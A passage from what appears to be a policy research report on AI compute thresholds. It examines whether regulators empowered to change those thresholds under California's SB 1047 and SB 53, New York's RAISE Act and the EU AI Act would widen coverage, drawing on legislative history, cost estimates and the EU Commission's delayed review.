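| $1.00 | 1.4 × 10^26 | No room | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.1-fold |
| $1.44 | 1.0 × 10^26 | No room | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3-fold |
| $2.00 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.4-fold | 7.2 × 10^24 | 4.2-fold |
| $3.00 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 2.1-fold | 4.8 × 10^24 | 6.3-fold |

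The chip's utilization matters as much as its price. A $2 chip at 20% utilization costs as much per operation as a $4 chip at 40%, and at that cost the Agency could usefully have lowered the training threshold almost threefold. With a $2 chip at 60% utilization, the Agency could not usefully have lowered the threshold at all.

The fine-tuning threshold left the Agency more room. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys 7.2 × 10^24 operations, while a run at the initial threshold of 3 × 10^25 costs about $42 million. The Agency could have lowered that threshold roughly fourfold before the minimum cost made further cuts ineffective. It had this extra room because the drafters set the compute threshold for fine-tuning at three-tenths of the one for training, but the minimum cost at only one-tenth.

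As under the July text, lowering the fine-tuning threshold would mainly have moved responsibility from the original developer to the fine-tuner. Officials could have brought more developers under the bill this way, including some much smaller than the leading laboratories. But each would have had to spend more than $10 million on compute to modify a model that had cost over $100 million, and Zvi expected developers to reach the fine-tuning threshold only rarely.

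The Agency's room to widen the law would probably have shrunk before it could act. If the number of operations a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, computing that cost $2 in August 2024 would cost about 90 cents by January 2027, when the first regulation was due. A run of 10^26 operations would then cost some $62 million, and the Agency could have added no newly trained models. A fine-tuning run of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $19 million, so the Agency could have cut that threshold by a little under half. At Heim and Koessler's lower starting price, the same run would cost just over $9 million, leaving no room. Rental prices might not follow that trend, though, and a chip shortage could push them up and give the Agency some of its room back.

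Zvi concluded that officials could make the bill cover fewer models but "cannot expand the definition in any meaningful way". He was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 2027, and presumed that 3 × 10^25 would cost less than $10 million. His conclusion looks right for newly trained models, but for fine-tuning it depends on which price one starts from.

The Agency could have raised either threshold despite the minimum costs, and Brookings points to such increases as a remedy if the thresholds ever became a problem. Once compute was cheap enough, only raising the training threshold could have affected coverage, by narrowing it. The $100 million minimum would itself have worked like a compute threshold that rises automatically, since the same money buys more operations as prices fall.

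This protection for small developers worked against the bill's purpose. According to Brookings, legislators added the cost test because cheaper compute would later let smaller companies build advanced models. The bill would have exempted those companies even if their models were as dangerous as the expensive ones it was written to control. The Agency had to make the definition apply to models that pose a significant risk, but it could not include one that fell below the cost threshold. Any drift from the bill's purpose would therefore more likely have made coverage too narrow than too wide.

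### Newsom's objection

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day, August 29, by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He mentioned the Board once, as a body that would oversee the development of large models, but did not discuss its power over the thresholds or complain that officials might widen the bill's reach.

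The cost minimums made this objection hard to answer, because even if the Agency had lowered the compute threshold to reach dangerous models below it, the bill would still have covered only expensive ones. A bill that let officials regulate small models would have met Newsom's concern but given the Division's critics much more to fear. Even without the cost minimums, lowering the threshold would have been a clumsy way to catch a small specialized model, because it would also have covered every harmless model of the same size.

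Newsom also thought the bill too broad because it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to follow actual risk, and wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". SB 1047's yearly update was designed to do this. It could adjust the compute threshold but couldn't replace compute and cost with the kind of risk assessment he described.

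Newsom agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence. After vetoing SB 1047, he convened a group of experts to propose a framework, and Wiener introduced a different bill, SB 53, the next year.

The Legislature never voted on whether to override the veto. Nobody took a seat on the Board, and the Agency never issued a regulation, so SB 1047 provides no evidence of whether officials with this power would have used it to widen coverage. Even if Newsom had signed the bill, the first update would not have been due until January 1, 2027.

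## State laws after SB 1047: California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, California legislators had much the same argument over SB 53, a milder bill that Wiener introduced in 2025. It mainly requires AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. An early version let the Attorney General redefine which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power before they passed the bill, so officials can now only recommend a change. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, creates an office that can make rules, but the statute defines which developers are covered. As of October 2026, no official in either state had changed who is covered.

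### The Attorney General's power in the July draft

The version of July 8, 2025 applied to any "large developer". The term initially covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 operations. From January 1, 2027, any definition the Attorney General adopted by regulation would have replaced this one. If there was no such regulation, the original definition would have stayed in force.

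The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed the power in full in its analysis of July 16. A new definition had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, as in SB 1047. It also had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The Attorney General had to take five things into account:

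- similar thresholds in international standards or federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers could tell, before training or releasing a model, that the law would cover them
- how simple it was to work out who was covered
- whether outsiders could verify the answer

The last three come from Newsom's expert group, whose report had compared possible thresholds on much the same grounds. They favour a simple number such as training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance, over a capability test like the one in the first drafts of SB 1047, which made developers guess how an unfinished model would perform.

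The draft also barred the Attorney General from covering developers that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier until a new law allowed it. If those developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a report and a proposal.

Suppose that in 2027 a company with $2 billion in revenue had trained a model that matched the best ones using only 3 × 10^25 operations. The Attorney General could have covered the company by lowering the compute threshold or adding a capability test. If a startup with $20 million in revenue had done the same, the Attorney General would probably have had to ask the Legislature first. This limit directly addressed the fear that officials would gradually extend the law to small firms.

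Companies between those two cases had less protection. The draft didn't define "well-resourced". The committee added a revenue minimum of $100 million on July 16, but only in the definition that the Attorney General could later replace, so a regulation that lowered the minimum to $50 million might have survived a challenge. SB 1047 had been stricter, since only the Legislature could change its dollar amounts. It had also required officials to use compute as the measure, whereas the committee's staff expected the Attorney General to be able to use capabilities or money instead.

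The Attorney General's incentives would have been mixed. The office handles much besides AI, so its status wouldn't have depended on how many developers it supervised. But only the Attorney General could sue developers for civil penalties under the bill, so one office would have decided both whom the law covered and whom to sue.

### The business coalition's objection

A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce made the clearest attack on this power, in a letter quoted at length in the committee's July analysis. The coalition wrote that the Attorney General should "by no means" have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who is subject to the law. It worried that overreach would stifle innovation among developers with fewer resources, and that the decision would be handed to a body that lacked expertise, without enough public input or legislative oversight.

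"Unfettered" was an exaggeration. Earlier in the same letter, the coalition described the rule against adding smaller developers without legislation, and the draft required the Attorney General to consider outside views. The complaint about expertise was stronger, because the bill created no technical staff or board to advise the Attorney General on where the frontier was.

The coalition also objected that the power was too narrow. It said the Attorney General could adjust the law only according to a developer's size, so evidence that a small developer's model was dangerous couldn't lead directly to coverage. The two complaints are hard to satisfy together, because an official who can act on any evidence of danger can also reach small firms. The coalition acknowledged this as "a tension at the heart of the bill". It raised the idea of an annual review by a legislative oversight committee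 without endorsing it, and suggested that the bill might refer to future national or international benchmarks.

The committee's staff wrote that the Attorney General "is required to" update the definition, but the bill said the Attorney General "may adopt regulations". As the coalition noted, the Attorney General could have reviewed the definition every five years instead of every year. The Attorney General could also lawfully have adopted no regulations, and the 10^26 threshold could have stayed in place.

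Supporters defended the power as something Newsom's own experts had recommended. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed to the expert group's advice that policymakers should be able to revise or replace thresholds over time. It also stressed that any new definition could include only well-resourced developers at the frontier.

Not every opponent made delegation a priority. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote on August 21 to oppose the bill and mentioned the Attorney General's power in a single sentence. Its five listed objections were that the bill regulated a technology instead of risky uses, was too prescriptive, defined catastrophic risk badly, required audits too early and made incident reporting unworkable. If the Alliance had expected the Attorney General to keep widening the law, it would probably have listed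 that too.

### The yearly review that replaced it

Wiener's September 5 amendments removed the power. In its September 11 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments also dropped the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue minimum from $100 million to $500 million.

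Newsom signed the bill on September 29, according to the law firm Steptoe, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law now covers developers at two levels. A "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents. A "large frontier developer", meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, must also publish a full safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

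The Department of Technology, which would have housed the Frontier Model Division under the first version of SB 1047, reviews these definitions, but changing them takes a new law from the Legislature. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department must assess recent developments and recommend to the Legislature whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

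The California Department of Technology's website lists the five factors from the July draft and adds a sixth. The Department must align its recommendation with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of the state law. The July draft only required the Attorney General to take federal thresholds into account. If Congress or a federal agency set a threshold of 10^27, the Department would have to recommend the same figure unless it undermined the state law, though the Legislature could ignore the advice.

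Under the statute, a frontier model should be one "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests that the threshold should rise as training runs grow. The committee's staff pointed to more efficient training as a reason for lowering it. The Department might have to address both developments in the same report. It could, for example, recommend a higher compute threshold to exclude ordinary models and a capability test to include an unusually efficient one. The staff expected the Department to be free to propose criteria other than compute and revenue.

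The law kept the July draft's division of labour for smaller developers. One of its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The law also closes most of the gap in SB 1047 for fine-tuned models. It counts operations used in fine-tuning and other later training as well as in the original run. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A firm that uses 10^23 operations to adapt someone else's 10^26 model therefore seems to stay outside the law, and no official can lower a separate fine-tuning threshold to bring it in.

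The definition still leaves room for interpretation because it doesn't mention the compute spent on generating synthetic training data. Counting that compute could mean that a model otherwise just below 10^26 is covered. The Attorney General still enforces the law and could argue for a broad reading in court, but can no longer settle the question by regulation.

The Department has begun its first review. It invited comments on each of the three definitions through an online form, planned information sessions on using it, and said it would consider only comments received before June 1, 2026. It may publish every response with the sender's name, which would let legislators compare the advice they receive with what developers asked for. The first report is due on January 1, 2027, and the state's register of reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions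 Code*, showed none on file in early August 2026.

The first premise of the mission-creep argument fails here because the Department can't change coverage on its own authority. Legislators would have to vote publicly on any widening, even if, as a critic could reply, they tend to accept whatever the experts propose. The Department also has little to gain from wider coverage, because other bodies receive the developers' reports.

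The drawback of this process is delay. Most California bills take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, so a change recommended at the start of 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. At the rate training runs have been growing, the recommended threshold could be out of date by the time it became law.

The business coalition still objected to the bill after the amendments. It complained in the September letter, which the committee quotes, that the bill now concentrated on large developers and left out small ones that could build dangerous models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. The full safety framework does leave out small developers, since it applies only above $500 million in revenue. But a small developer that passes 10^26 operations still has to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. The quoted passages contain no complaint about the Department's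 review.

Anthropic, which had objected to the Frontier Model Division's guidance in 2024, supported SB 53. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates" and for exempting smaller companies.

### New York's new office

The New York Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without giving any official the power to adjust its definitions. California's committee staff noted the contrast with SB 53, which at the time still gave the Attorney General such a power.

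Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the amendments aligned some key definitions with California's and gave rule-making authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

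The office reports to the head of that department. It receives developers' disclosure statements and incident reports, and can enforce parts of the Act against large frontier developers. It may also adopt rules as needed "to implement the provisions" of the Act, in the words of IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

A power to implement a statute is normally narrower than a power to amend it, so on that wording the office could not lower a compute threshold written into the Act. It could probably clarify terms that the Act leaves vague, such as which operations count towards the total or when a developer is operating a model in New York, and a broad reading of those terms would cover a few more developers. The office has more obvious room to demand more of developers already covered, for instance by asking for more detail in disclosure statements.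 Anthropic had this kind of worry about the Frontier Model Division.

The office's funding comes closer to the situation that Niskanen's theory describes. Large frontier developers pay for its work on disclosure through a pro rata assessment, which divides the cost among them, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. But unlike a fee per developer, this assessment does not by itself bring in more money when the number of developers grows. If the work costs $5 million a year and the developers share it equally, five developers would pay $1 million each, and ten would pay $500,000 each.

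So extra developers would bring in more money only if they gave the office more work and the office could pass on the higher cost. Developers already covered would have a small reason to welcome newcomers, who would share the bill. They would also have a reason to complain if the total grew, and their complaints would serve as the kind of fire alarm that McCubbins and Schwartz described. Both incentives would probably be weak at these amounts if New York follows California's revenue minimum, because $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

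Developers have to register from November 2026, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the office had no enforcement record as of October 2026. Its first annual report on AI safety will come in 2028, according to an online encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The office's first rules will probably be more informative, because they will show whether it reads the Act's terms broadly.

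### Federal law

No federal law appears to have displaced either statute as of October 2026. When Newsom signed SB 53, Steptoe noted that the Trump administration had used its AI Action Plan to threaten states whose AI rules it considered burdensome. Members of Congress were also proposing bills to override state AI laws, though Steptoe thought the bills were unlikely to pass. California later collected comments for its first review, and New York completed its amendments in 2026.

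Legislators in California and New York gave state officials some power to accept federal standards for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as an accepted route for reporting incidents if they are at least as strict as the state's own rules. Davis Polk describes a similar power for the New York office. These powers could spare developers from reporting the same incident twice, but they do not change who is covered.

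### How the designs compare

The table sets the two laws beside the vetoed SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53.

| Design | Threshold | Who may change it | Procedure | Used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Government Operations Agency, for the compute figure only | Yearly regulation, with the Board's approval | Never in force |
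| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 10^26 operations; committee added revenue over $100 million | Attorney General | Regulation; a new law needed to add smaller or lagging developers | Removed before the bill passed |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature | New law, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Comments closed June 2026; first report due January 1, 2027 |
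| RAISE Act, as amended | Key definitions aligned with California's | Legislature; the new office may make rules to implement the Act | New law for the definitions, rules for details | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 were both signed in 2026, but who may change their coverage remains unconfirmed, so neither law is yet evidence for or against the mission-creep argument.

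There is good evidence that opposition to delegated power changed the design of SB 53. The business coalition attacked the Attorney General's authority in July, legislators removed it in September, and the committee's staff recorded that the removal was meant to address opponents' concerns. But the staff did not name the opponents or say which argument had persuaded Wiener, and the change was one of many concessions in the same package.

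Any claim that the mission-creep argument itself had this effect is an inference. The coalition argued that the choice belonged to the Legislature, that the Attorney General lacked expertise and that officials might overreach. In the passages the committee quotes, the coalition did not claim that the Attorney General would want to keep adding developers, and the full mission-creep argument depends on that premise about incentives.

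New York offers even less support for the idea that fear of mission creep shaped these laws. Its amendments added a specialized office with rule-making power and a fee on the developers it supervises. Six months earlier, California had settled for advice from an existing department. Hochul and the legislators may have thought fixed definitions were enough protection, or they may simply have wanted someone to administer the law.

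## The EU Commission's power to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, the kind of power that California's legislators removed from SB 53. The Commission must change the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art. As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power. The threshold was still the one negotiators agreed on in December 2023, despite French, German and expert calls to raise it.

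### How the figure entered the Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025). In November 2023 France and Germany asked negotiators to withdraw the planned rules for these models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting early in response. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports that the two governments argued the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as the French startup Mistral.

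Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise on November 28. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) set the compute threshold at 10^26, the figure President Biden had used in his executive order a month earlier. It also presumed that a model had a significant impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there had access to it. The Commission could have updated both numbers by implementing act, a measure that a committee of national officials normally votes on before the Commission adopts it. Spain wanted to keep implementing acts because they gave governments "a higher level of involvement", but expected to concede some delegated acts to Parliament.

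Members of Parliament had suggested distinguishing between models by criteria that could change with the technology, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. In early December, the European Commission's next draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), cut the compute threshold tenfold, dropped the presumption based on business users and switched to delegated acts, which Parliament can veto.

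| Text | Compute threshold | Presumption from business users | Commission's power to change the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of November 28, 2023 | 10^26 | 10,000 | "Is empowered" to, by implementing act |
| Draft of early December 2023 | 10^25 | None | "Is empowered" to, by delegated act |
| Article 51 as enacted | 10^25 | None | "Shall", by delegated act, when necessary |

It is unclear why the threshold was lowered to 10^25 FLOPs, but the change determined whether the upper tier would cover any models at the start. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) counted GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no models then on the market.

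Hacker, a law professor, still thought 10^25 was too high. On December 10, two days after the deal, he asked the Commission to use a delegated act to lower it to 10^24, which would have brought in GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. This was one of the earliest requests to widen the Act's coverage, and it came before the Commission had the power to do so. He argued that models of that size already posed safety and cybersecurity risks, and cited an estimate that compliance would cost their developers roughly 1% of total development costs.

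Some national leaders thought the deal already went too far. President Macron said it was "not a good idea" to regulate AI more than other countries did, and Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, warned that the strict rules for large models could put smaller companies and new entrants at a disadvantage. Both complaints, recorded in Akin's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position*, were more about the strictness of the rules than the exact threshold.

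At a press briefing on December 11, Commission officials already called 10^25 an "initial threshold", and one said "It could go up, it could go down", according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reports that the Commission also indicated that negotiators had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, but had not discussed whether it applied to any existing one. Those two statements about the negotiations are hard to reconcile, and they left later officials without a clear account of which models the threshold was meant to cover. That makes it harder to tell when the threshold no longer serves its purpose.

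### The presumption and the right to rebut it

Under Article 51, a GPAI model with high-impact capabilities is placed in the upper tier, as a GPAI model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has these capabilities. The Commission can also decide to place an individual model in this tier.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains that the Act expects developers to know before training ends, because they allocate compute in advance. A company that has budgeted for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations therefore can't wait until it has tested the finished model to notify the Commission.

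With its notification, the developer may argue that the model doesn't belong in the upper tier. According to a European Commission Q&A, the grounds can be that the model falls short of the most advanced ones or that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. The model stays in the upper tier while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, so a developer that waited for the decision before complying would already be late.

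This right softens the effect of an outdated threshold, because a developer whose model is well behind the frontier has an obvious case to make. But the Act allows such arguments to succeed only "exceptionally". If most models above 10^25 FLOP became ordinary, the Commission would have to grant exceptions routinely, one case at a time, whereas raising the threshold would settle the matter for all developers at once.

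### The duty to update

Under the third paragraph of *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The early December draft had only empowered the Commission to act. By writing "shall", the legislators turned that option into a duty. The Commission accepts the duty in its guidance for developers, where it writes that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary".

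The Commission's duty to update the threshold has no deadline, and the Commission makes the first judgment about whether a change is necessary. The EU's biocides law, by contrast, gave the Commission until December 2013 to adopt delegated acts setting criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. A government that sued over the AI threshold would have to prove that a change had become necessary, which is much harder than showing that a deadline had passed.

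The Commission could also widen coverage by using its power to supplement benchmarks and indicators. For example, it could treat a high score on a set of difficult tests as a sign of high-impact capabilities, and so cover an unusually efficient model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations without changing the compute threshold. Under Recital 111, officials are expected to add such measures, but these measures would bring back the uncertainty that critics found in the first drafts of SB 1047.

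The paragraph refers to "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but only paragraph 2 contains a number. The wording most likely comes from an earlier draft, since the November text had the Commission updating two numerical thresholds. An ambitious official might claim that it also allows changes to the conditions in paragraph 1, including the requirement of high-impact capabilities. That would be a much larger power than changing a figure, and the Treaty limit on delegated acts would probably rule it out.

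### Why the definition points upward

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, not by a fixed level of danger. This definition tends to push the threshold upward as those models improve.

Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 operations. If better algorithms make every developer three times as efficient, a model trained with 10^25 operations improves, but so does the leading model, which was still trained with fifty times as much compute. Progress that all developers share is therefore no reason to lower the threshold. As the largest runs grow, however, a model trained with 10^25 operations falls further behind the leading models, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

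Lowering the threshold would require evidence that efficiency is improving unevenly across developers. In the same example, a developer would have to be more than fifty times as efficient as the leader to match the leader's model with fewer than 10^25 operations. In practice the necessary advantage could be smaller, because a developer can train on a stronger model's outputs and capabilities don't rise strictly in proportion to compute.

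The Act's definition refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models without saying when. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". A later version, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, presents updates to the threshold as a way to keep singling out those models. Someone who wanted a lower threshold could argue, though the Commission has not, that the definition means the models of 2024, when the Act took effect. The standard would then be fixed, and shared progress would justify repeated cuts, as it would have under SB 1047's reference to performance "in 2024".

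### Whether the Commission could lawfully lower it

A lower threshold could be lawful if the Commission showed that several models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP were as capable as the most advanced models. The paragraph on updates lists "algorithmic improvements" among the developments that may call for a change, and it does not limit the Commission to raising the threshold.

Hacker's argument for 10^24 would be a weaker basis for lowering the threshold. It rested on the dangers of particular models, regardless of what the best models could do, while the Commission's power exists to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. The argument has some support in Recital 111, under which thresholds should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk as well as of capability (as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk). A court might give that phrase some weight, but a recital can't override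 the article it accompanies.

Lowering the threshold would also be a clumsy response to a single efficient developer. If one company matched the frontier with 4 × 10^24 operations, a threshold of 3 × 10^24 would catch its model and every mediocre model trained with the same amount of compute. The Commission could instead designate that model alone. Developers of the other models could cite that option in court, because EU law requires measures to go no further than their purpose needs.

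Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a delegated act may change only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the legislature must decide the essential ones itself. In a 2012 case about patrols at sea borders, the Court of Justice held that provisions are essential when they require political choices that belong to the legislature. A modest change to the compute threshold should pass this test, since the legislators expressly let the Commission change the number and described what should guide such changes.

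The Treaty might not allow a drastic change. If the Commission lowered the systemic-risk threshold to 10^23 operations, the guidelines' rough cutoff for counting as general-purpose, nearly every general-purpose model would start in the upper tier and the Act's two-tier distinction would almost disappear. Raising the threshold so far that no model reached it would be open to the same objection, because no model would start in the upper tier. The Treaty therefore gives some protection against extreme changes, but much less against a threefold cut backed by a plausible technical report.

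### Who can stop a change

Article 97 of the Act gives the Commission this power for five years from August 1, 2024, and renews it automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the period ends, around November 2028. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force would remain in force.

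Before it adopts a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months. An objection from either institution stops the act. Neither can amend it, so if the Commission chose 10^26, members who wanted 3 × 10^25 could only accept or reject it.

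These checks are stronger than the ones in SB 1047, which would have given the Legislature no veto over a new threshold, but they are harder to use than they look. Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority, meaning most governments, representing most of the EU's population. France and Germany couldn't block a lower threshold by themselves, even if it hurt Mistral. They would have to persuade many other governments or win the vote in Parliament.

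The veto also works only against changes, so Parliament and the Council cannot use it if the Commission leaves the threshold alone. Revoking the Commission's power to change it would only make an update harder. Parliament and the Council could amend the Act, but under EU rules the Commission normally has to propose the amendment first.

The Commission can also change its guidelines on the Act without giving Parliament or the Council a formal chance to object. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. They can determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^24 operations for its main run and 10^24 to generate synthetic data, of which it keeps a tenth. The guidelines count the discarded data too, so the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the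 model is presumed to pose systemic risk. If only the data it kept counted, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 and the presumption wouldn't apply. Such effects are small compared with a tenfold change in the threshold, but they show that the Commission can widen coverage without the Article 97 procedure.

### The review so far

The Commission began discussing a change in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it claimed to have built for a fraction of the usual cost. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Pinsent Masons that many models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He repeated that the threshold should change over time but did not say whether it should rise or fall. In March 2025 the Commission said that its AI Office would clarify how it classified models, drawing on research by the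 Joint Research Centre.

On July 30, 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to update the threshold and would inform member states of the plan at the September 18 meeting of the European AI Board, which consists of their representatives. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted one that was easier to use. The Commission preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

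No delegated act followed that autumn. In early February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the year, which the news service MLex saw. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the list included a review of the compute threshold. The top priority was the procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models, including safeguards and fines. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was uncertain whether this meant dropping that work for the year.

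On April 9, the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi noted that day that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier, and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months.

Parliament and the Council had their own chance to change the threshold when they adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on May 29. This law amends the AI Act and postpones many of its rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on July 27, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Parliament and the Council kept the 10^25 figure, and under the consolidated text the Commission still "shall" update it. The legislators therefore share responsibility for the old number with the Commission, although they may have assumed that a delegated act was coming.

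The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments and pointed to advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts. By late November the Commission did not appear to have published a draft delegated act, opened a consultation on one or adopted a new threshold.

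This doesn't fit well with the prediction that officials will seize a chance to widen their reach. They had a public request for a lower threshold in December 2023 and, after DeepSeek, a respectable technical argument for one, but they didn't act on either. They may have left the threshold alone because that also widens coverage, without a public decision or a possible veto. The February list is some evidence against this, because a body content to let coverage grow had little reason to make the review a priority. Delay and competing work seem more likely explanations, though the Commission hasn't published its reasons.

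### Reasons to wait and reasons to act

Regnier's two developments are the closest thing to an official explanation for caution. If some evidence supports a higher threshold and some a lower one, a regulator may want to learn more before choosing. But the two developments don't really require opposite changes to the threshold. The Commission could raise it to exclude the models that have fallen behind, and designate the few efficient ones that haven't, which Regnier noted it could do based on their capabilities. Mixed evidence is therefore a better argument against lowering the threshold a lot than against raising it.

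Developers also need to know the rules before they commit money to a training run, and Bertuzzi describes the threshold as a test of how the Act combines adaptability with legal predictability. This need for predictability is also a stronger argument against lowering the threshold than against raising it. A company that plans a run of 8 × 10^24 operations under the present rule would face new duties if the threshold fell to 5 × 10^24 before release. If the threshold rose to 10^26, a company with a run of 3 × 10^25 would lose duties it had expected. Its plans would still work, though it might resent having paid for compliance that later competitors could skip.

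Doubts about using compute as a criterion give officials another reason to hesitate. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning among the developments that undermine compute thresholds. Any new figure might become outdated as quickly as the old one, so the Commission could reasonably prefer to develop better criteria first. This argument is less convincing because the February list put the criteria for systemic risk among the items to postpone.

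Politics may also have made a higher threshold awkward. Pinsent Masons points to US vice-president JD Vance's criticism of EU technology rules and to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's pledge to cut red tape in AI. Raising the threshold would have suited that pledge, but it might also have looked like a retreat under American pressure. That could be one reason the Commission wanted to treat the threshold as a technical matter, separate from simplification.

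The legal case for acting rests on the word "shall". Once the Commission accepts that the threshold should pick out the most advanced models, a figure that also covers many models well behind them is too low. The practical case is that putting off the review to save staff work now will create more later, because every developer above the threshold sends a notification, may argue for an exemption and then needs supervision.

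A late decision would also take months to come into effect. If the Commission adopted a new threshold on December 1, 2026, the usual objection period would run until March 2027, or until June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. At the recent growth rate of training compute, the largest runs could grow by 40% to 50% in those three months and more than double in six. A threshold that matched the frontier on the day of adoption would be below it by the time the change took effect, so the Commission would have to set the threshold above the current frontier or expect to change it again soon.

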